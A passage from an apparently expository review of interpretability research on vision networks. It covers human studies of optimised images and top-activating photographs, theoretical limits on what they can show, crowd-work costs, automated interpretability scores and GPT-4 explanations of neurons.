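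This check is weak, partly because the 15 units came from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two networks in the harder task. A smooth activation curve also doesn't rule out a change of content, such as the shift from national symbols to ethnicity in CLIP's East Africa unit. If the two kinds of image produce overlapping activations, the plot shows one smooth slope.

The drop may therefore have occurred because people misunderstood the references, or because the references didn't show what excites the unit at more ordinary levels of activation. In either case, the strongest images are a poor guide to most of what the unit does, which is why the researchers who studied the curve detectors sampled images from the whole range.

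### Answers by elimination

Participants can use the weak references as a shortcut. If several of them show corn and so does one of the two test photographs, a participant can reject that photograph and choose the other without knowing what excites the unit. Three participants in the 2020 study said the weak references played an important part in their decisions.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this shortcut in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They took trials from the 2023 experiment and replaced the nine strong references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs contain little or no information about what excites the unit, so people should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The 2020 experiment without references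 could not have revealed this, because it removed the weak references along with the strong ones.

The networks' different baselines make their scores harder to compare. In 2023, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and find that the order reverses, with people scoring 23 points above baseline for ResNet-50 and 27 points above for the transformer.

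An alternative to subtraction is to calculate the share of mistakes that the strong references removed. For ResNet-50, mistakes fell from 40% to 17% of answers, and for the transformer from 46.4% to 20%. The reduction is about 57% in both cases, so the two networks are equal by this measure. A difference of three points between networks in this task therefore probably means very little.

The shortcut doesn't explain why participants did better with photographs than with optimised images. In some trials of the second 2020 experiment, they saw only strong references, so they had nothing to eliminate, and they still did better with photographs.

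### Directions and features

All the experiments up to 2023 tested one unit at a time. This assumes that a network gives each thing it represents its own unit, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the assumption cannot be entirely wrong, because people do better than chance. But if a network spreads some information over many channels, low scores may mean that individual channels were the wrong thing to explain, however good the images were.

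Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared units with directions in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. To find directions, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but allows no negative numbers. Put the activations of a layer's p neurons on n images into a table A, with one row per image. The method looks for two smaller tables such that

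A ≈ Z Dᵀ

Each column of D is a direction, and each row of Z lists how much of each direction to add together to get one image's activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the first responding to cats and cars and the second only to cats. A cat produces activations of (4, 4) and a car (4, 0). The cat's activations are four times the direction (1, 1), and the car's are four times the direction (1, 0). The photographs that activate the first neuron most strongly are a mix of cats and cars, but those with the most of either direction show only cats or only cars.

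The researchers began with 80 units in each of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and searched for ten directions in the activations of its layer. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest across those photographs. In three experiments, 481 participants saw reference images for either the unit or the direction and chose the test photograph that matched the strongly activating ones. They did consistently better with directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was also easier to understand than VGG16 when people judged directions, but not when they judged single units.

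The researchers kept only the most common pattern among the photographs that activated a unit most strongly, and discarded any others. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, a direction for cats is easier to recognise, but people can't learn from it that the unit also responds to cars. The scores show that directions have clearer meanings than units, but not that people can now predict everything a unit does.

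The 2026 study went further and dropped the choice between two photographs altogether. Colin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of six vision transformers. Two of these had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, networks trained on very large datasets for general use, and included CLIP and two versions of DINO. For each feature, people saw a MACO image and nine photographs with heatmaps that marked where the feature was active. They then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. Other participants described the feature in words. Across both tasks, 377 people passed the checks, 228 of them in the pointing task, according to a shorter paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

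To score a click, let p be the share of pixels in the new photograph's heatmap that are cooler than the clicked one, and m the share that are cooler than the heatmap's average. The score is

0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on a spot of average heat scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest spot scores 1. If 80% of the pixels are cooler than average and the person clicks on one that is hotter than 90% of the picture, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75. The researchers call 0.5 the chance level, but a person who clicked at random would average 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the fraction of pixels cooler than average. That is 0.35 in this example. The scale is therefore stricter for features that are active in a small area.

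| Network | Training | Median pointing score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled photographs | 86.0% |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | labelled photographs | 80.3% |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7% |
| DINOv3 | images without labels | 79.6% |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4% |
| DINOv2 | images without labels | 71.0% |

Each of the four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the network of matching size trained on labels. The size of the gap depends on the heatmaps, which only estimate where a feature is active. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another attribution method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from about six points to less than two. DINOv3 and CLIP also overtook ViT-S.

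Colin and colleagues found no significant relation between people's scores and the networks' performance on three visual tasks, which supports the 2023 finding that better networks are not automatically easier to understand. But they tested only six networks, so they could easily have missed a real relation. They also found larger differences between networks than the earlier experiments did.

The networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas scored highest. The clicking task may favour such features because they give people an obvious place to click, but the same pattern appeared when people described features in words. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relation among individual channels and found none. The results need not conflict, because the first comes from comparing networks and the second from comparing channels.

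People's confidence was again a poor indicator of how well they understood the features. Those who described features in words were most confident about DINOv2's, even though DINOv2 came last in the pointing task and their descriptions agreed less for it than for any other network.

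## Theory and consistency checks on optimised images

At best, an optimised image shows the one input that excites a unit most. It doesn't show how the unit responds to anything else. Suppose only five images exist, and two units respond to them as follows:

| Image | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 10 |
| Fox | 8 | 1 |
| Cat | 6 | 3 |
| Car | 3 | 6 |
| Cup | 1 | 8 |

Both units respond most to the dog, but they rank the other four images in opposite orders. Someone who saw only the dog might describe both as detectors of dog-like animals. That description would fit unit A but be badly wrong for unit B, which responds more to a cup than to a fox.

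Real units have slightly less freedom. Their activations change gradually as the pixels change, so images almost identical to the best one also excite them. But Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove that even very simple units can disagree about the rest. A version of their example uses an image of two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and two linear units:

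C = 3x₁ − x₂ + 1

D = x₁ − 3x₂ + 3

Both units reach their maximum of 4 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are swapped. An all-black image gives C an activation of 1 and D an activation of 3, while an all-white image gives C 3 and D 1. So someone who knew only a unit's best and worst images and their activations couldn't tell whether it responds more to an all-white image or an all-black one.

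The best input for the earlier unit with weights of 3 and 4 was a scaled copy of its weights, because the limit applied to the length of the whole input. Here each pixel has its own limit, so optimisation pushes every pixel to one end of its range, and the result shows only the sign of each weight. A limit on length would distinguish C from D, because their best inputs would be about (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, −0.95). But reading weights off a picture this way requires already knowing that the unit is linear.

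### What a guarantee would require

Geirhos and colleagues call optimised images reliable for a class of units if a person can use them to predict how strongly those units respond to new images. For each unit, the person receives the images that activate it most and least, along with both activations, and can use any rule to make the prediction. The same rule must work for every unit in the class and every possible image. The prediction can be exact, within a chosen margin of error, or only about whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

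A person who knows only that a unit's activations run from 0 to 10 can always guess 5 and never be wrong by more than 5. The main theorem states that, for units in neural networks, no rule can guarantee a smaller error.

The proof constructs two units that have the same best and worst images but differ as much as possible somewhere in between. For example, both units might take a single pixel as input and give 0 for black and 10 for white. One stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.5, and then rises to 10. The other reaches 10 by 0.5 and stays there, so at 0.5 their activations are 0 and 10. The person has the same information about both units and so must make the same prediction, which is wrong by at least 5 for one of them. A small network can compute either function, so knowing that the unit belongs to a network doesn't help.

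| What the person already knows about the unit | What the best and worst images guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it is a black box) | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It belongs to a neural network | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| Brighter pixels only ever raise its activation, or only ever lower it | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| Its activation is a convex function of the pixels | The error can still reach a quarter of the range |
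| Its activation cannot change faster than a known rate | Whether an activation is nearer the maximum or minimum, if the rate is low enough |
| It is linear, with several inputs | Nothing in general, as units C and D show |
| It is linear, with one input | Exact prediction |
| Its activation never changes | Exact prediction |

There is no guarantee for a black box because nothing connects its peak response to its responses to other inputs. A guarantee would require assumptions so restrictive that no interesting unit in an image classifier satisfies them.

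The theorems are consistent with the experiments in which people shown optimised images predicted activations better than chance. A rule for predicting activations from these images can be right about many real units. The theorems show only that other possible units would have the same images but violate the rule. The rule's reliability in practice depends on how often training produces such units. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which training could easily produce. They acknowledge that nobody knows how likely this is, and that finding out would require solving large open problems in the theory of learning.

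The theorems probably have little bearing on typical trained networks. They concern a rule's error on the worst possible image, which may be noise that no camera would record. One theorem covers trained networks, but its counterexample can come from a network trained on entirely different data. Researchers also rarely treat a network as a black box. Those who studied the curve detectors, for example, did not rely on optimised images alone. Still, the theorems show that an optimised image alone cannot prove a description correct.

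If simple functions are easier to predict from their peaks, people should understand nearly linear units better. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet, using human scores from the 2023 experiment on nine networks. For each unit, they started from 20 strongly activating photographs, optimised each for 512 steps, and measured the angle between successive gradients. For a linear unit this angle is zero, because the gradient never changes. People found units with smaller angles in the first steps somewhat easier to understand (rank correlation −0.36). The relation weakened when they included all the steps, and a second measure of linearity showed no relation, so Geirhos and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

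### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues also checked experimentally whether optimised images misrepresent an ordinary network. They used units in the last layer because each has a known category. If an optimised image for "cat" shows how GoogLeNet recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons in the layers before the output as a photograph of a cat does.

For each layer, they listed all the activations that an image produced and compared the list with that of another image. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank in the list. If d₁ to dₙ are the differences in rank for the n neurons, and no two activations are equal, then

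ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose four neurons have activations of 9, 5, 2 and 0 for one photograph and 7, 8, 1 and 0 for another. The first two neurons swap ranks, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2/60 = 0.8. ρ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Photographs of different things also have something in common, so the raw correlation means little by itself. The researchers therefore compared three kinds of pairs: two photographs from the same category, two photographs from different categories, and a photograph with an optimised image for its category. They then rescaled the result:

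score = (ρ_optimised − ρ_different) / (ρ_same − ρ_different)

The score is 1 if the optimised image resembles photographs from its category as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. For example, correlations of 0.40 for the same category, 0.30 for different categories and 0.31 for the optimised image would give a score of 0.1.

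The experiment used ten randomly chosen categories and ten optimised images for each, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, excluding any that the network had misclassified. The researchers compared only a sample of the possible pairs because they estimated that a full comparison would take about 1,800 years. By their count, GoogLeNet has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the largest outputs 802,816 numbers.

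The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, a photograph of a cat was no more similar to an optimised image of a cat than to a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The later rise doesn't prove that the two kinds of image reach the output in the same way, since optimisation forces the last unit's activation to be high.

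Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural images, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It compares activations position by position, so an ear on the left of one picture does not match an ear on the right of another. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, whereas optimised images often repeat a pattern all over, and this difference could lower the score even if the same channels were active. The score is also unstable in layers where photographs from the same category are barely more alike than photographs from different categories, because it then divides by a small number. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding layers where the gap was below 0.01 and averaging each score with those of neighbouring layers. The low scores in the middle layers are still hard to dismiss, because these layers detect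 textures and parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should contain.

A reviewer asked whether optimised images fail because they differ from the photographs the network was trained on. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other sets of photographs, one of which contained no ImageNet categories. In all but the last few layers, photographs from the same category in these sets still resembled one another much more than optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs. So a moderate change of dataset does not explain the result, though a much larger difference between optimised images and photographs still could.

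The check covered one network, one method and only category outputs, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) provides related evidence from optimised images that consist of a few marks on a white canvas, yet produce nearly the same final representation as a chosen photograph. Gradually blending such an image into the photograph often made the similarity drop sharply before it recovered. If the sparse image were a faint version of the photograph, the similarity should have risen steadily. But blends are also unnatural pictures, which may account for part of the drop.

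### Methods that stay closer to photographs

Geirhos and colleagues recommend running their check on every new method. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so for a method that starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximises

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h is the list of activations in a chosen inner layer. The second term keeps these activations close to those for the photograph. Ordinary optimised images again did badly, this time with Pearson correlation averaged over all layers. The accentuated images resembled photographs from their category even more than those photographs resembled one another.

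This result is partly built in, because the method starts from a photograph and penalises departures from its activations. If λ were large enough, the image would hardly change and would pass the check without showing anything about the unit. A natural-looking result can also mislead. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the picture changed substantially, although the network had detected nothing like a school bus in the original. In a small test with atypical photographs, people predicted activations correctly 58% of the time with accentuated images and 56% of the time with top-activating photographs.

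Researchers have mostly tested later methods in other ways. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that images made with MACO are closer to photographs from the same category in a vision transformer's intermediate layers than images made with the 2017 method. This comparison ranks the two methods but doesn't establish whether MACO's images would pass the check. Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of their distribution-matched images to the intended category, compared with 29.4% of MACO's, but this tests only the output. Their method would probably do better on the check, again partly by construction, because it copies activation patterns from photographs in several inner layers. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) applies the idea behind the check to attribution, comparing activations layer by layer to detect attribution maps that produce the right output through the wrong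 internal features.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the search for a single best image is itself the problem, because in a space with many dimensions the peak is rarely typical. For example, if every pixel value is drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution, the most probable image is plain grey, yet a random draw never looks plain grey. The paper proposes sampling many images instead, from the distribution

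q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · a(x))

where p(x) is how common an image is among natural images and β sets how strongly the unit's activation counts. Suppose 90% of natural images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 2. With β = 1, the shares become 74%, 20% and 6%. Strongly activating images become more common, but moderate ones remain, whereas a search for the maximum would find only the last group.

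In practice, the method uses an image generator in place of p. Four people rated sets of images for 100 features of DINOv3 on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced each set. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. The raters did not compare either method's images with top-activating photographs, which had been more useful than optimised images in earlier experiments. The paper acknowledges that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that the network uses.

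Geirhos and colleagues give an example of how an optimised image could pass their check and still mislead a reader. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. An optimised image of a realistic cow on grass would pass, but a reader would probably mistake the unit for a cow detector.

### The same questions about top-activating photographs

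Top-activating photographs pass the check automatically because they are photographs, but the theorems can be extended to them. Two simple functions can share the same five or ten best inputs and still behave very differently, even close to those inputs. One can also build a network whose optimised images or top-activating photographs do not reflect how it normally behaves.

Photographs have problems too. A few extreme examples can dominate the top of a list ranked by activation. Choosing at random from all photographs above an activation cutoff avoids this but, according to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, tends to select photographs just above the cutoff. If the number of photographs halves with every one-point rise in activation, half of those above any cutoff lie within one point of it. A small change in the cutoff can then replace many of the selected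 photographs and lead to a different description of the neuron.

Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use optimised images to explore rather than confirm, and to combine them with photographs. The essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems had also described optimised images as exploratory. The advice applies equally to top-activating photographs, which also show only the peak of a unit's response.

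Confirming a description requires testing it on new images, which can provide a kind of guarantee that the theorems do not rule out. If a description correctly predicts whether a unit responds to 95 out of 100 randomly chosen photographs, it is probably right for between 89% and 98% of photographs from the same source, whatever function the unit computes. This guarantee applies to the average photograph, not the worst possible image. It is also not very informative for a unit that responds to one photograph in a thousand, because predicting "never responds" would be right 99.9% of the time. A useful test therefore has to include enough images that activate the unit.

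## The human labour per neuron, and scoring without people

To describe a unit by hand, someone has to look at its images, write down what they have in common, and check that description against other images. Doing this thoroughly for the ten curve detectors took months. Crowd workers are much faster but less careful. Researchers pay them by the task, so studies that use crowd workers show what each part of the work costs.

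### What the work costs

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) used human descriptions of 20,272 units in seven vision networks to train a program called MILAN. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk described each unit. Each worker saw the 15 images that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and summarised those regions in one sentence. This took about 30 seconds and paid 8 cents, so each unit took about a minute and a half of work and cost 24 cents. The whole collection comes to about 500 hours and $4,900.

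The three people often described the same unit quite differently. The researchers measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two sentences and gives 1 when the sentences are identical. The average for two descriptions of the same unit was between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network. One unit received "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three may fit the same 15 pictures, but only "long, thin objects" suggests that the unit would respond to a photograph of a pencil. One quick description is therefore weak evidence of what a unit responds to, and paying for several multiplies the cost. New kinds of images may also require new descriptions, since *CoSy* (2024) notes that MILAN's dependence on this collection limits its use on other tasks.

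The best price information for checking comes from the 2023 study of nine networks, in which people chose between two new photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, or about 30 responses and $3.57 per unit. Workers earned $2.79 for a task with 40 real trials, so 30 responses should cost $2.09. Also paying for the 43% of responses that failed the study's quality checks would raise the price to about $3.67, close to the published estimate.

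Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, estimated that the nine-network study cost at least $12,000 and that testing the more than 70 million units of 835 networks would cost over $1 billion.

| Work | Units | Total cost | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing three descriptions of each unit, for MILAN | 20,272 | about $4,900 | $0.24 |
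| Testing all of GoogLeNet (estimate) | about 7,000 | about $25,000 | $3.57 |
| Testing units from nine networks | 767 | at least $12,000 | at least $15.65 |
| Testing 835 networks (estimate) | over 70 million | over $1 billion | about $14 |

The nine-network study looks expensive per unit because the researchers tested many units more than once, with different reference images or harder photographs. Its 76,000 accepted responses amount to about 2,500 sets of 30, which cost roughly $4.70 each. The billion-dollar estimate seems to apply the study's higher cost per unit to every unit. At $3.57 each, 70 million units would cost $250 million, which is still far beyond any research budget for this purpose.

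All the testing prices are for measuring whether people can use a unit's pictures. Participants don't write down what the unit responds to, so $25,000 would buy a score for every unit in GoogLeNet but no descriptions. Thoroughly checking a written description costs far more, about $600 by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues' estimate.

### More units, and then more features

The work of looking at images and writing descriptions grows in direct proportion to the number of units, because each unit has its own images and needs its own description. The work of checking grows the same way if every description has to be right. But a researcher who only wants to compare the average scores of two networks can test a sample, which doesn't have to be larger for a larger network. In a pilot study for the nine-network experiment, scores had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across units.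 From this, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that they needed about 86 units per network to detect a difference of 10 points, and settled on 84. The same number would be enough for a network with a million units, but the researchers would learn almost nothing about the individual units they didn't test.

Networks have also grown. The 835 networks average about 84,000 units each, twelve times as many as GoogLeNet, although the two counts may include different kinds of layers.

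Sparse autoencoders raise the number much further. For a layer with 64,000 features (64 for each of 1,000 neurons), writing three descriptions of each feature would take 1,600 hours and cost about $15,000 at the rates paid for MILAN. Testing the features at $3.57 each would cost about $228,000. These figures cover only one layer of one network, and retraining the autoencoder can produce a new set of features to describe.

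### A computer takes the test

A participant choosing between two photographs can succeed by noticing which one looks more like the strong references. Software that measures how similar two pictures look can do the same. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used this to define the Machine Interpretability Score.

Call the strong reference images E⁺ and the weak ones E⁻. For a test photograph q, let s(q, E) be its average similarity to the images in a set E. The computer first calculates how much more the photograph resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

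D(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It does this for the strongly activating test photograph, q⁺, and the weakly activating one, q⁻. The estimated chance of choosing correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(D(q⁺) − D(q⁻)) / α))

and the score is the average of p over 20 such pairs. If both photographs resemble the strong references equally, relative to the weak ones, p is 0.5, the same as guessing.

The constant α controls how quickly p rises as the difference grows. The published formula multiplies by α, but the published value of 0.16 makes sense only as a divisor. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 would keep every score below 0.66, and many scores are higher. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. The differences are 0.30 and −0.10, which gives p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.40/0.16)) = 0.92.

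The similarity measure, DreamSim, combines several vision networks that its developers adjusted to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike. The researchers also used people's answers to set α, but only the answers for 5% of the tested units. The method therefore still relies on human labour, but the labour no longer grows with the number of units. Scoring all of a network's units takes less than an hour on average on one graphics processor, and scoring all 835 networks took about 1,000 hours. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a comparable saving for language models, where a newer way of scoring descriptions of features costs about 150 times less than the original.

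### How closely the score follows people

The machine's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores across the units that people had tested in 2023. The human scores are uncertain because each unit had only about 30 answers, and in a simulation of this uncertainty, the highest correlation one could expect was about 0.82. The close match depends on using DreamSim to measure similarity, since two older measures reached correlations of only 0.52 and 0.70.

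For averages over whole networks the correlation was 0.98, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The 14 points come from only nine networks, two of which appear several times under different conditions. These conditions apparently include the harder versions of the task, on which any sensible measure should give lower scores. The two older measures did equally well here.

Zimmermann and colleagues also made predictions before testing people. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from those in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had tested. The high group's scores averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low group's averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. Then 236 people did the usual task. They did best on the high group, worst on the low group, and in between on units chosen at random. The correlation between predicted and human scores was 0.85. Picking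 extreme units tends to raise a correlation, but the human scores were also close to the predicted values, which is good evidence that the score works on new units of these networks.

The automated score substitutes for the human test, so it has the same weaknesses. Its formula includes the weak references, so the computer can also succeed by elimination. For each unit, the procedure takes the 200 photographs that activate it most strongly and the 200 that activate it most weakly, uses 180 of each as references and tests on the remaining 20 of each. The 200 strongest are about one in 6,500 of the photographs in ImageNet, and a high score is little evidence of how the unit responds to the rest. A polysemantic unit can score well too. If half of its strongest images show cats and half show cars, a new photograph of a cat will still resemble the strong references more than it resembles a set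 of unrelated pictures.

Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as the chance that people predict a model's behaviour correctly with it, minus the chance without it. The Machine Interpretability Score estimates only the chance with the explanation.

### Scores for 835 networks

The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units scored about equally well in every network, so most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. In the networks with the widest spread, the scores formed two clusters, one just above 0.5, where people would be close to guessing.

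More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The human study had found no such relation when people saw photographs, but it compared only nine networks. Many of the 835 networks are variants of the same few designs, so there are fewer than 835 independent comparisons. The relation also appeared within a single network. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet, its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined while accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.

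Before any training, the same network scored well above 0.5, apparently because its units depended heavily on colour. A unit with random weights can therefore show a recognisable pattern in the images that activate it most strongly.

Wider layers also scored higher, as the superposition hypothesis would predict. The correlation between width and score was 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers, but the researchers calculated it from the averages of five groups of layers. Averaging hides the variation between individual layers, which could be large.

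The comparison with sparse autoencoders gave mixed results. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the original units averaged 0.912 and the autoencoder features scored about the same. In a less interpretable layer of ResNet-50, the average rose from 0.854 to as much as 0.922, a modest gain given that there were ten times as many features to describe as units. But the score is poorly suited to this comparison, because a unit with several meanings can still score well, and autoencoders are meant to separate those meanings.

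### Measuring clarity and mixed meanings

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, score units without imitating a choice between photographs. Their software, SemanticLens, crops each top-activating image to the part that excited the unit. A large vision network such as CLIP or DINOv2 then turns each crop into a list of numbers, v. Clarity is the average similarity over all pairs of the unit's n crops:

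clarity = [sum over all i ≠ j of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)] / (n(n − 1))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A separate measure looks for mixed meanings. The software sorts the crops into two groups, adds up the lists in each group to get g₁ and g₂, and calculates

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(g₁, g₂)

Suppose a unit's top ten crops show five cats and five cars, with a similarity of 0.8 within each kind and 0.2 between kinds. Its clarity is 0.47. A second unit, whose crops all have a similarity of 0.47 to one another, has the same clarity. Their polysemanticity differs, at 0.76 for the first unit and 0.19 for the second.

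Dreyer and colleagues compared their measures with the judgements of crowd workers and found correlations above 0.74. In one experiment, people saw three sets of images, two from the same unit and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. They were right 85.6% of the time, and the software more than 97%. The researchers acknowledge that the people may have been hurrying. The agreement may also be overstated, because the researchers discarded 49 of the 108 sets of answers in this experiment. They expected people to be less confident when the sets looked more similar to them, and some of the exclusions removed people who did not show this pattern.

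SemanticLens and the Machine Interpretability Score give different results for better-trained networks. Dreyer and colleagues found clearer units in a more extensively trained, more accurate version of ResNet-50 than in the ordinary version. They examined only the layer before the output, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over nearly all layers, so both results may be right. However, when Dreyer and colleagues trained smaller networks on a few categories, longer training reduced clarity.

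Another of their measures, redundancy, is relevant to the amount of work required. It is the average similarity between each unit and the other unit most like it. The better-trained ResNet-50 has more than a hundred units related to dogs. If many units share a meaning, a person could describe the group once, which would save labour but lose detail, since units with similar images can serve different purposes. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a fish, which are similar by the software's measure but may matter for different categories.

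### A score without a description

Suppose the dog-fur channel and a curve detector both have a Machine Interpretability Score of 0.95. Their images are equally easy to match, but the score doesn't show that one responds to fur and the other to curves. A researcher who wants to know which units a classifier uses to recognise dogs still has to look at the images or have software describe them.

Researchers can use the scores to decide which units to examine. If a tenth of GoogLeNet's 7,000 units scored close to 0.5, skipping them would save about 17 hours of annotation at MILAN's rate, leaving about 157 hours for the rest. Researchers can also use the scores to compare training methods. Dreyer and colleagues found that penalising activity during training made units clearer and less polysemantic in almost all the networks they tried.

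Training a network directly for a high score is riskier. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that it could produce networks that score well but that people still cannot understand. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports a related problem in language models, where shortcuts in the evaluation data can inflate the scores of written explanations.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest replacing DreamSim with a model that handles both images and text, which might supply a description along with the number.

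## Turning images into words automatically

Neurons inside language models are the most direct to describe automatically, because the inputs that excite them are already text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 XL and kept the 20 that excited each neuron most. GPT-4 received each piece as a list of tokens (words or parts of words). According to EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, each token was on its own line, followed by the neuron's activation. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of the neuron from these lists.

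Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability* how the researchers then scored the explanation. A separate model, the simulator, received the explanation and some text, but no activations, and predicted the neuron's activation for every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 9 for the words "The cat slept on Monday". Given the explanation "days of the week", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8. The correlation is 1, because correlation ignores scale. Given "words with a capital letter", it might predict 8, 0, 0, 0 and 8, which gives a correlation of 0.61.

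A stricter score measures whether the explanation captures what matters to the rest of the network. The researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measure how much GPT-2's predictions of the next token change. They compare this with the change that results from replacing every activation with the neuron's average:

score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average)

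If the two changes are 0.002 and 0.010, the score is 0.8. This score takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that the company published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 explanations, roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. They improved much more when the researchers had a computer search for directions that were easy to explain, instead of explaining neurons. In one layer, the average rose from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for directions. However, the search selected directions to maximise the score, which partly accounts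 for the high average, and the network may not use a direction that is easy to explain.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron activates for all text about the concept in its explanation and for no other text. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates. Atkinson and Feucht report that the same researchers, Huang and colleagues, also objected that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague. Results have since improved. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (November 2026), the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters summarised work by the company Goodfire in which automatic explanations did predict what neurons in language models do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used automatic descriptions to help choose neurons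 that detect harmful text.

Vision units need an extra step that turns pictures into words, because a list of pixel values would be nearly useless to GPT-4. Anything lost in this step will be missing from the description. The simulator also has no simple counterpart for vision, because predicting a unit's activation for a photograph requires first judging whether the description fits the photograph. Many vision methods instead generate new pictures from the description and measure how the unit responds.

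### Choosing from a list

The earliest method leaves the translation to people, who label the pictures in advance. Bau and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as Network Dissection, which Oikarinen and colleagues call perhaps the first automatic method to produce text descriptions of individual vision units. It uses Broden, a dataset whose labels show, pixel by pixel, where each of about 1,200 concepts appears. The computer enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of each image and marks the pixels where the activation exceeds a cutoff. For each concept, it then counts pixels across the whole dataset and calculates

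overlap = (pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept) / (pixels that are marked, labelled or both)

This ratio is called intersection over union, and the concept with the highest ratio becomes the description.

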